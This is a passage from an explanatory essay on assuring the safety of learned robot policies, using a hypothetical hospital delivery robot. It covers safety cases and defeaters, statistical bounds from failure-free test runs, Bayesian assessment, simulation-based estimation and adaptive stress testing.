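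York has since combined SACE and AMLAS with a third method, for ethical arguments. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* calls the combination the BIG Argument. Ethics matters here partly because the people who accept a risk often don't bear it themselves. On the ward, the manufacturer and the hospital would accept the risk, but the patients would bear most of it.

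### A standard that keeps the checklist

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020 and aimed mainly at vehicles without a human driver. It requires the manufacturer to write a safety case and have it independently assessed, but it does not specify a required number of test miles or a maximum crash rate. New UN rules for automated vehicles also require a safety case.

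UL 4600 also contains long lists of topics for the safety case to address. Some topics are mandatory, and manufacturers can leave out others if they give a reason. Unlike an ordinary checklist, these lists mostly name issues to consider and leave the solution open. A team that had forgotten battery fires would find them in the lists, but would still have to argue that its protection was good enough.

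Other methods similarly reintroduce lists. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) uses one from manufacturing. For each process behind the vehicle, engineers consider the people, machines, materials, methods, measurements and organisational environment involved. In practice, then, safety cases tend to include checklists. This seems sensible, since checklists are good at preventing known omissions but worse than arguments at exposing weak reasons.

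### Recording reasons for doubt

Writers of a safety case naturally collect reasons to believe it. Under Assurance 2.0, which the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, they must also collect reasons to doubt it, called defeaters.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the London consultancy Adelard, used this approach in a set of templates for Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl. The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, monitors, learned sensors and later changes to the system. They distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false, such as a video of the arm hitting a patient who wasn't reaching. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim, such as the absence of confused patients from the trial, which leaves open how the arm behaves around them.

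The manufacturer could answer that doubt by running more trials with actors who imitate confused patients, which would add evidence to the safety case, or by keeping the robot off wards where such patients stay, which would narrow the top claim.

The templates also require a "side claim" to justify each step of the reasoning. To get from G1.1 and G1.2 to G1, the writers would have to claim that the base and the arm are the only parts that can injure someone by contact. Once they write this down, the claim looks doubtful, because a heavy tray could fall on a patient's foot.

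Assurance 2.0 also gives a useful way to judge evidence, which is to ask how likely the same result would be if the claim were false. Suppose an assessor thinks G1.2 has a 50 per cent chance of being true. In an easy trial, a safe arm would pass 98 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 70 per cent. After a pass, the probability that the arm is safe is

0.98 / (0.98 + 0.70) ≈ 58%

A safe arm might pass a harder trial only 90 per cent of the time, and an unsafe one 10 per cent. A pass then raises the probability that the arm is safe to 90 per cent. Passing the harder trial is much better evidence of safety, although a manufacturer that mainly wants a clean record would prefer the easy one.

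### Arguments for robots that take instructions

Classical safety cases assume a fairly stable design with known ways of failing. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that modern AI breaks this assumption, since developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. They offer patterns for four recurring situations:

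- developers keep discovering new abilities and failures through testing
- no agreed right answer exists, so they compare the system with whatever it replaces
- the model changes after approval
- the decision depends on whether a risk stays below a threshold

The second and third patterns would be useful for the ward robot. Its makers might argue that it delivers trays at least as safely as nurses do, and they might build its policy on another company's model, which that company could update without warning. But the study's worked example is a government system for evaluating tenders, so it doesn't test the patterns' value for robots.

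Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026), in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, address a different weakness, the vague description of the robot's surroundings. They propose a model that links conditions by cause and effect and that software can check. For the ward robot, such a model might record that night causes dim light, which causes the camera to miss a foot. It might also record that more patients are under blankets at night, which hides their feet. Separating these two causes lets engineers work out whether brighter lamps would help and derive a lighting requirement, which they could not do from a statistic showing only that the robot misses more feet at night. The paper's examples come from driving. The model would help to close the semantic gap only for the causes that somebody thought to include.

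A robot that takes instructions in words can also cause harm by obeying them. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, give the example of a car that reverses on request without properly checking the situation. Their method, RAISE, starts from the car industry's usual hazard analysis. Because that analysis covers only what can go wrong, a car that refused every instruction would do rather well in it. They therefore add "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction.

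Engineers can use one argument pattern to argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions and another to argue that it accepts suitable ones. They split both claims by driving situation, such as crossing an intersection, overtaking or reversing.

Yu and colleagues tried RAISE on SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives a simulated car using a camera. They listed five functions and nine driving situations, and built part of a safety case for the claim that SimLingo is safe enough to use in the CARLA driving simulator. They concluded that the safety of an instruction depends heavily on context, so engineers must label each instruction as safe or dangerous for the situation at hand. For a hospital robot, "Bring the tray here" is harmless on an empty ward but dangerous if a patient is in the way.

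The case study shows that engineers can fill in the patterns for an existing model, but it is much weaker evidence that SimLingo is safe. The last step of RAISE is to search the system's existing documents for evidence for each claim, so the finished case can be no stronger than the evidence in those documents.

Evidence of that sort is hard to get. *Language2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for driving models that take instructions, found that neither good driving nor success on individual instructions establishes reliable control by language. Models sometimes followed an instruction but failed when testers reworded it. So 500 refusals of improper requests would not be enough to support claim G2.2. Testers should also reword each request, and pair it with a proper one in the same scene to check that the robot isn't just ignoring speech.

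### The Nimrod and the case against safety cases

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that leaking fuel had probably ignited on a hot pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades and that a careful safety case should have identified.

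Haddon-Cave's review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". The independent adviser, QinetiQ, had not read the manufacturer's reports properly before supporting the result. Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise.

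He nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter and having the people responsible for the aircraft write and use them themselves. He also wanted to call them "risk cases", so that writers would not start by assuming the aircraft was safe. A long argument is harder to check than a list, so neglect may be easier to miss in a safety case, although people can fill in a checklist just as thoughtlessly.

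Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a related criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that agrees with them, and that they should try to show that it is unsafe instead. Defeaters and AMLAS's rule that developers may not see the verification data both respond directly to this problem, but neither fully solves it. A manufacturer that writes its own defeaters can choose doubts that are easy to answer, so outsiders should write some of them. Adelard took its templates to two workshops for this purpose, with experts from Britain's defence ministry, the United States and Germany.

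There is no agreed way to measure how much confidence a safety case deserves, even an honest one. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each of the six second-level claims for the ward robot. The probability that all six are true is about 74 per cent if they are independent, but it could range from 70 to 95 per cent depending on how the doubts overlap. For a real case with hundreds of claims, the range would be too wide to be useful.

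*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses a more elaborate calculation. It attaches a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, to the assurance claim points, with variables that include data quality and test coverage. But someone still has to supply the probabilities. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve proposed ways of calculating confidence and found plausible cases in which each gave misleading results. Bloomfield and colleagues call such calculation a research topic and mostly settle for judging whether any significant doubts remain. This is probably the right choice for now, although it means that two competent assessors can disagree and neither can prove the other wrong.

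The assessors' competence is itself a problem, because anyone assessing the ward robot's case would need to understand machine learning, safety engineering and hospital work, and also be good at spotting bad reasoning. In 2006, William Greenwell and colleagues found fallacies in all three of the published safety cases they examined, so errors of logic do get past reviewers. Patterns help by showing an inexperienced assessor what a complete argument should contain. Lee and colleagues also propose software that would check a safety case for completeness and consistency. It could report that G1.2 has no evidence attached, but judging whether a video log is good enough evidence is harder, and a hospital would most need an expert for that.

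Whether safety cases prevent accidents is largely unknown. David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill reviewed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners for their NASA report, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017). They sorted the claimed benefits into seven groups and gave evidence for and against each, but much of that evidence was experience and expert opinion. Comparing accident rates is difficult because serious accidents are rare, and an industry that adopts safety cases usually changes other rules at the same time. A more practical experiment would be to plant known faults in a robot's design and count how many of them assessors find with a safety case, with a checklist and with both.

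## How much can test runs show?

In the ward robot's safety case, the claim that the arm keeps clear of patients depends on a video log of 10,000 trial deliveries. Suppose the log shows no collisions. A perfectly safe arm would produce such a log, but an arm that hits a patient once every 20,000 deliveries on average would also produce it about 61 per cent of the time. Engineers therefore can't conclude from the log that the arm is safe, but they can work out which collision rates would make a log with no collisions unlikely.

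### Counting clean runs

Let p be the probability that the robot fails in any single run. If the runs are independent, so that one result doesn't change the chances in the next, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any p that would give them a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The cut-off is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 0.05, which is

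p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below 1 per cent.

| Clean runs | Failure probability, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | below 26% |
| 50 | below 5.8% |
| 300 | below 1.0% |
| 10,000 | below 0.03% |

The 95 per cent figure means that a robot with a failure probability above the bound would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. People often mistake it for the probability that the robot is good enough.

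A similar calculation works for hours of operation. A robot with a constant rate of λ dangerous failures per hour gets through t hours without one with probability e^(−λt). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/t. To show with 95% confidence that the ward robot has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, testers would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. That is 342 years for one robot running day and night, or 125 days for a fleet of 1,000. The video log covers only 2,500 hours, so even if it shows no dangerous failures, it is compatible with a rate 1,200 times the target. The target is only illustrative, since no standard sets one for a whole hospital robot.

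A robot whose rate of dangerous failures is below the limit may still fail the test. If its true rate is half the limit, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. If its rate is a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74 per cent. Testers can decide in advance to allow one failure, but they need about 4.7 million hours to support the same claim.

If the trial takes place on real wards, it also exposes patients to the danger it is meant to rule out. A robot exactly at the limit would have three dangerous failures, on average, in 3 million hours. This risk is one reason some proposals rely partly on data gathered after release.

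### Aircraft and cars

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli did similar arithmetic for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers with a single copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

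Butler and Finelli also examined whether developers could shorten testing by measuring how quickly a program improves as they find and fix faults, then extrapolating. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 between the first fix and the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

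Reliability improves more slowly than testing time grows, because testing reveals the most frequent faults first. In one command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

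They also asked what someone with no other knowledge of a program should expect after seeing it run for t₀ hours without failure. Under their model of ignorance, the probability that it will run for a further t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of another equally long clean period is therefore one half. After the 2,500 hours in the video log, the ward robot would have an even chance of completing another 2,500, but only a 0.25 per cent chance of completing a million. The second figure is low because a short trial provides little evidence about a much longer period, so it doesn't mean that the robot is bad.

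Developers can't establish a strong claim just by multiplying weaker ones, because separately written programs may fail on the same inputs. Two vision programs that each miss one patient in a thousand would both miss only one in a million if their errors were independent. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others for any program. Both programs are likely to miss a foot under a blanket, for example, so testers would have to measure how often they fail together, which again requires a very long test.

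The best-known calculation for cars is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. It uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars have no higher death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If the cars did have fatal crashes at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

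Test runs are much more informative about less rare events. Americans report about 77 injuries per 100 million miles driven, so a few million miles without an injury would show that an autonomous car does no worse. A hospital could learn a lot about how often a robot drops trays from tests, even if it learned little about how often the robot breaks someone's hip.

Littlewood and Strigini later objected, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), to readers who thought they had claimed a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. IEC 61508 takes a similar position, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The standard highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its strictest integrity level, but states that very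 high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

Test runs can show the most when danger arises only in rare situations that testers can stage. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Suppose the ward robot fails dangerously only when a confused patient grabs its arm, and that such grabs happen once in 500 hours. The robot would meet its target if it mishandled fewer than one grab in 2,000. Actors could test that with 6,000 staged grabs, which would take about two months at 100 a day. This approach depends on the actors behaving like patients and on grabs being the only source of danger.

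### Adding what engineers already know

Engineers usually know something about a robot before they test it. They may have verified its brakes or have records from an earlier model. Bayesian statistics combines such knowledge with test results, but the usual methods need a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few engineers could justify a complete prior. When a test produces no failures, the conclusion also depends heavily on which prior they choose.

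Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial description of the assessor's prior beliefs. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) start with the assessor's confidence that the system meets an engineering goal and a lower limit on the failure rate that current technology could achieve. Many prior distributions fit these two statements. Zhao and colleagues prove which one gives the least favourable answer and use it.

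Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident, before any trial, that the ward robot meets a goal of at most one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, which is a hundred times stricter than the target. If the trial produces no failures, the least favourable distribution puts 90 per cent of the prior probability on a failure rate exactly at the goal and the other 10 per cent on a rate just above the target. A robot with a rate just above the target is unacceptable, but it is less likely to fail during the trial than any worse robot.

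After 755,000 clean hours, the calculation is:

- Robot at the goal: 0.9 × e^(−0.00755) ≈ 0.893
- Robot just above the target: 0.1 × e^(−0.755) ≈ 0.047
- Probability that the robot meets the target: 0.893 / (0.893 + 0.047) ≈ 95%

This is about a quarter of the 3 million hours needed without prior knowledge. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because this 95 per cent really is a probability that the robot is good enough, given the assessor's starting point. Less confident assessors need more hours:

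| Prior confidence that the robot meets the goal | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.75 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million |
| 10% | 5.2 million |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. Assessors who were 90 per cent confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. With 10 per cent confidence they would need 476 million.

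The 90 per cent is hard to justify. A manufacturer might cite its record, but Littlewood and Strigini show that a short record is weak evidence. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success in the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would give 90 per cent. For the ward robot, though, each "success" means fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, and demonstrating that for just one of the earlier robots would take 300 million hours without a dangerous failure.

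Zhao and colleagues suggest a more promising source of confidence, a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means. The ward robot's scanner and brakes could serve as this subsystem for collisions with the base, but they would justify little prior confidence in the arm's safety.

A single failure also greatly increases the number of miles this method requires. To support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, Zhao and colleagues need 3.9 billion miles, while an ordinary Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion. Under the least favourable distribution after a death, a good car would be almost perfect and hardly ever kill anyone, so one death is strong evidence that this car isn't a good one.

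The method also needs detailed records. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider software that can stop a self-driving car from carrying out a planned movement. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They show that if the log records errors without their type, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Some errors are hard to classify. When the ward robot brakes and nobody gets hurt, someone has to work out what would have happened if it had kept going.

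### What robotics laboratories measure

Robotics researchers typically run each policy only 10 to 60 times in each setting, because someone has to reset the scene after each run and large policies are slow (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025, *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*).

Ten test runs reveal very little about a system's true success rate. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives 95 per cent intervals for that rate of 72 to 100 per cent after ten successes out of ten, and 24 to 76 per cent after five out of ten. *HAF-VLA* (2026), on a policy for humanoid robots, reports ten real-world runs per method and task, and warns against treating differences between the resulting scores as statistically significant.

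Somewhat larger samples are enough to tell two policies apart when the difference is large. In *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026), the new method assembled a gear in 25 of 30 runs, while the best alternative succeeded in 11. The intervals for their success rates, 66 to 93 per cent and 22 to 55 per cent, don't overlap. But *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that telling a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one takes about 356 runs of each policy.

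Researchers need about 100 runs to report a single success rate to within ten percentage points, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026). *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, gives the same minimum for conclusions about individual tasks. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* also notes that even RoboArena, which compares policies over thousands of runs at seven institutions, gives no confidence intervals.

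Researchers can save runs by stopping as soon as one policy is clearly better. But if they keep checking the scores and stop when the gap looks convincing, they will too often pick a winner by chance, because each check is another opportunity to mistake luck for a real difference. Snyder and colleagues, at Toyota Research Institute and Princeton, designed a statistical test that avoids this. Researchers first set a maximum number of runs and an acceptable risk, usually 5 per cent, of wrongly declaring a winner. A computer then spreads that risk evenly over the planned runs and calculates how large the gap must be to stop after each one.

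Snyder and colleagues applied the test to results from real robots:

| Comparison | Success rates | Runs of each before a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after shorter or longer training | 56% and 92% | 19–23 |
| Cleaning a spill, with unfamiliar or familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 8–13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with the policies Octo or OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | none after 100 |

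The ranges arise because the stopping rule depends on the maximum number of runs researchers set. For the carrot task, they would probably have to plan for up to 500 runs of each policy if the true success rates equal the observed ones.

This kind of early stopping wouldn't shorten the ward robot's trial, because 3 million hours is already the minimum for a trial without failures. Testers could stop early only if the robot failed.

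Recording more than success or failure can also reduce the number of runs needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends early stopping to other kinds of score. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which researchers needed 80 pass-or-fail runs to establish a difference, but only 18 when they scored partial progress. A safety test could similarly record how close the arm came to each patient. Engineers would then have to make an assumption about how often a near miss becomes a collision, as Short did about red signals and railway accidents.

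*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes particularly carefully designed trials of large behaviour models, which are policies that learn many tasks from demonstrations. Toyota Research Institute trained several of these models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and compared them with policies trained for a single task. It did 1,800 real-world runs, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. The tasks included turning a mug upright, coring an apple and installing a part on a bicycle.

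The people judging the runs didn't know which policy was controlling the robot. For each starting scene, they tried every policy in random order, so that a change in the lighting would not consistently favour one of them. Between runs they restored the scene by matching the camera view to a stored picture. They judged each run by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other staff rechecked about 27 per cent of a larger set of nearly 2,700 runs and disagreed about success in 2.3 per cent of them.

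Models trained on many tasks and then given extra training on one did better overall than policies trained on that task alone. For setting a breakfast table, such a model did better even with only 15 per cent of the task's demonstrations. Results for individual tasks were less clear: 50 runs were enough to establish a difference in success rate on only two of five complex new tasks in the real world.

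This design is good for finding out which policy is better, but a certifier needs to know how often one policy fails. The Toyota team chose difficult tasks, aiming for success rates near 50 per cent, where differences are easiest to see. The team cautions that the absolute rates depend on how hard it made each task. Reviewers' mistakes also matter more when failures are rare. At four deliveries an hour, the ward robot's target allows one dangerous failure in 4 million deliveries. If reviewers misjudged even one delivery in a thousand, their mistakes would far outnumber the real failures.

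### From the test to the ward

To apply these bounds to future use, engineers must assume that test runs and later runs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probability of any pattern of successes and failures. In practice, the test must contain the same mix of situations as the robot's later work, and the robot must not change in between or act differently during tests.

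The mixture matters because an overall figure can hide a weak spot. The Toyota team pooled results from different tasks to compare policies, and *Memory Without Curation* (2026) follows its method. Both acknowledge that pooling treats the results as exchangeable. Suppose the ward robot completes 300 deliveries without a failure, 15 of them at night. The upper bound on the failure probability is below 1 per cent overall, but 18 per cent for night deliveries. A hospital that plans to use the robot mainly at night should use the night figure.

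Runs may also not be independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials can be linked if they share a set-up or operator, or run one after another. If the 300 deliveries went to only ten patients, and the robot's success depends entirely on who the patient is, then the test effectively has ten results, and the robot could fail with up to 26 per cent of patients. Similarly, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* says that researchers who claim a policy can handle unfamiliar objects should count the objects they tried rather than the runs.

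The same problem affects large fleets. A thousand robots with the same policy share its faults, so a thousand robots on similar wards may repeat nearly the same test. They would also finish their 3 million hours in 125 days, so a trial that ended in September might not include any winter blankets or Christmas decorations.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a robot was trained or tested and those in which it is used. In the spill-cleaning test, Snyder and colleagues changed only the towel and the mug, and the same policy's success rate fell from 80 to 28 per cent. The Toyota team also saw success rates fall on most tasks when it changed the objects or the robot station. But performance can also improve. In one simulated task, a Toyota model never left its starting position in 89 of 200 ordinary runs, a fault that didn't appear under the altered conditions.

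Littlewood and Strigini wrote that engineers had no way to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another. The safest response for the ward robot is to restrict it to wards like those in the trial and to test it again before using it in other kinds of wards.

Software updates raise the same problem even if the ward doesn't change. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do. Strictly, then, the count of clean hours restarts at zero after every update.

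Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the evidence from an old version an assessor can keep for a new one. In their example, the old version of a self-driving car has completed the 69 million miles it needed. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs about 19 million more miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. This is because the assessor had 90 per cent confidence that the old version was a hundred times safer than human drivers, but has only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

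Frequent updates can therefore leave too few hours on each version to support a strong statistical claim. If the ward robot's manufacturer retrained the policy every month, a fleet of 1,000 would run for about 730,000 hours on each version. Even with no dangerous failures, those hours alone would support an upper limit of only about four such failures per million hours.

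## When do simulated runs and automatic judges count as evidence?

A manufacturer that retrains the ward robot's policy every month can test each new version overnight in a simulated ward. The simulator computes how objects would move when the robot acts and what the robot's cameras would show. Engineers can repeat one delivery a thousand times and change only the lighting, which they can't do on a real ward because the patient and the blanket also move. Engineers can also make a simulated patient fall in front of the robot or grab its arm without endangering anyone.

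The main problem with simulated runs is that a robot may succeed in simulation and fail in reality. Simulators get friction, lighting and the look of surfaces slightly wrong, and a learned policy can be sensitive to all of these. A simulated gripper might hold a wet cup that the real one would drop. Running more simulations doesn't fix this. Suppose the robot drops one tray in 1,000 in the simulator and one in 100 on the ward. A million simulated deliveries would give a very precise estimate of the simulated rate, but they wouldn't show that the real rate is ten times higher.

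### Comparing simulated and real runs

Engineers make paired runs to find out how far they can trust a simulator. They run the robot in a real scene, rebuild that scene in the simulator and run the same policy there. The difference between the average results is the simulator's bias. The correlation measures how closely the simulated results follow the real ones from scene to scene. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if the simulated results don't help predict the real ones.

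A simulator can have no bias and still have a low correlation with real results. A robot might complete 80 per cent of deliveries both on the ward and in the simulator, but fail in dim light on the ward and near curtains in the simulator. The averages would match only by luck, and would stop matching if the hospital took down the curtains.

Pairing simulated runs fairly with real ones takes a lot of work. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested a robot arm on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They matched the simulated cameras to the real ones and scanned the laboratory background. Because a small shift in an object's position can change the result, they ran 20 simulations from slightly different positions for every real starting position and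 averaged the results.

### What 100 real runs can be worth

Engineers can use paired runs to correct a real trial for luck in its choice of scenes. The usual method is the control variate, a quantity that is cheap to measure and correlated with the one of interest. The estimate is

real average − β × (simulated average in the paired scenes − simulated average in many other scenes)

where β is a multiplier that engineers choose. Suppose the ward robot completes 80 of 100 real deliveries. In simulated copies of those 100 scenes it completes 85, but over many thousands of other simulated scenes from the same ward it completes only 80 per cent. The 100 real scenes were probably easier than usual, so the estimate should come down. If β is 0.8, it falls by 0.8 × 5 = 4 points, to 76 per cent. A constant bias in the simulator does no harm here, because it cancels in the subtraction.

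Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best β and the precision it gives. With n paired runs, k further simulated runs and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate is

(σ² / n) × (1 − ρ² × k / (k + n))

where σ² is the variance of the real results. Real runs alone would give σ²/n. If ρ is 0.8 and k is very large, the second factor is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so 100 real runs are worth 100/0.36 ≈ 278. With only 1,000 further simulated runs, they are worth 239.

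| Correlation | Worth of 100 real runs, with 1,000 further simulated runs | With unlimited simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 109 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 129 | 133 |
| 0.8 | 239 | 278 |
| 0.9 | 379 | 526 |
| 0.95 | 557 | 1,026 |

Making a simulator match real runs more closely therefore usually helps more than making it faster. At a correlation of 0.3, even unlimited simulation adds the equivalent of only ten real runs.

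Luo and colleagues found that simulated runs made an estimate much more precise in one case and barely helped in another. For a car at intersections, they measured how close it came to other vehicles in 138 real drives and in simulated copies of those drives. The real and simulated measurements had a correlation above 0.9, and adding 781 further simulated drives made the estimate as precise as one from 807 real drives. For a four-legged robot trying to walk at a commanded speed, the correlation was only 0.07, and 400 further simulations reduced the estimate's variance by less than half a per cent. They then used 50 of the 200 real runs to train a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6 per cent overall because those 50 runs were no longer available for the estimate.

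Badithela and colleagues applied a closely related method to two policies that pick up objects and put them down. They scored each run from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success). One policy had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, and the other was π0, a vision-language-action model with extra training on seven objects. They used 60 paired trials at a time and added several hundred or more simulated ones.

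| Test | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy on many objects | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | about −0.05 | none |

The variance formula predicts a saving of nearly half at a correlation of 0.72. The actual saving was smaller, probably because Badithela and colleagues fixed β at 1 and required confidence intervals that are valid even for small samples. They had good reason for that requirement, because when they used one simulator in place of reality so that they could check the answers, the ordinary control-variate intervals could become less reliable as they added simulated runs.

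The last two rows differ only in whether the test includes the hardest starting position. The simulated results separated that position from the easy ones, but they didn't predict which runs from the easy positions would go badly. The correlation therefore depends on the simulator, the policy and the mix of scenes. A manufacturer that measured a correlation of 0.8 across a whole hospital couldn't assume the same correlation for the night shift alone.

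Measuring the correlation accurately also requires a lot of data. With 60 pairs, an observed value of 0.72 is compatible with true values from about 0.57 to 0.82. Distinguishing one correlation from another takes several hundred pairs, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*.

Sometimes engineers can't make pairs because they can't measure where everything was in the real scene. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) instead use a network that predicts success from a description of the scene, such as a photograph. For a block-stacking robot, they trained the network on 5,000 simulated runs and then on some of 100 real ones. They applied it to 200 photographs of real starting scenes from which they never ran the robot, and corrected its average error using real runs it wasn't trained on. The resulting estimate had lower variance than one based on the real runs alone.

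The same method can reuse tests of older software, which would help with the ward robot's monthly updates. In a driving experiment that used detailed simulation in place of reality, Luo and colleagues had 200 tests of the current policy and 1,000 of each of five earlier versions. The variance fell by 38.4 per cent, which made the 200 tests worth about 325. Tests of earlier versions only improve the predictions. The correction still comes from tests of the current version, so a worse update would not get credit for its predecessor's good results.

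All these gains are for averages, such as the share of deliveries completed, and they help much less with rare dangerous failures. If 2,500 hours of real trials contain no dangerous failure, engineers can't calculate a correlation, because the real results never vary. Even if they knew the correlation was 0.95 and could apply the tenfold gain in the table, the ward robot would still need about 300,000 clean hours instead of 3 million.

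### Searching for failures

Random simulation is also slow to find rare failures, because a simulated ward robot that just met its target would fail dangerously only once in a million simulated hours. In adaptive stress testing, a second program chooses what happens around the robot and learns by trial and error how to make it fail. Lee's *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes the method as a search for the most likely path to a failure. The method suits learned policies because it can be used without knowing how the robot's policy works inside. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an early use, in which researchers looked for the most likely ways a mid-air collision could happen despite a prototype avoidance system.

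*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes the problem as

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t ∈ E

Here each s is the situation at one moment, each a is what the search program does next, and E is the set of failures, such as collisions. The program might make the patient turn over, then dim the lights, then push a chair into the robot's path. The simulator assigns each event a probability, and the search favours likely events because a collision that requires five unlikely events in a row is less useful to know about than one that requires only a dropped blanket.

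The failures this search finds don't give a failure rate. The rate is the total probability of all the paths that end in failure, and the search looks for the single most likely one. If that path has a probability of one in 10 million, there could be no others or a million others about as likely. The number of failures found doesn't give the rate either, because it depends on how long and how well the program searched. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the method tends to rediscover the same types of failure and to find ones that no system could have avoided. They added knowledge about driving to the search, which then found a wider variety of failures.

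Engineers can sometimes calculate a rate if they know exactly how much more often they made the dangerous event happen. Suppose a simulated patient grabs the ward robot's arm in half of 10,000 deliveries, and the robot fails dangerously in 50 of them, always after a grab. On the real ward, a grab happens once in 2,000 deliveries, which is a thousand times less often. Each failure therefore counts as a thousandth, and the estimated rate is

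(50 / 10,000) × (1 / 1,000) = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per delivery

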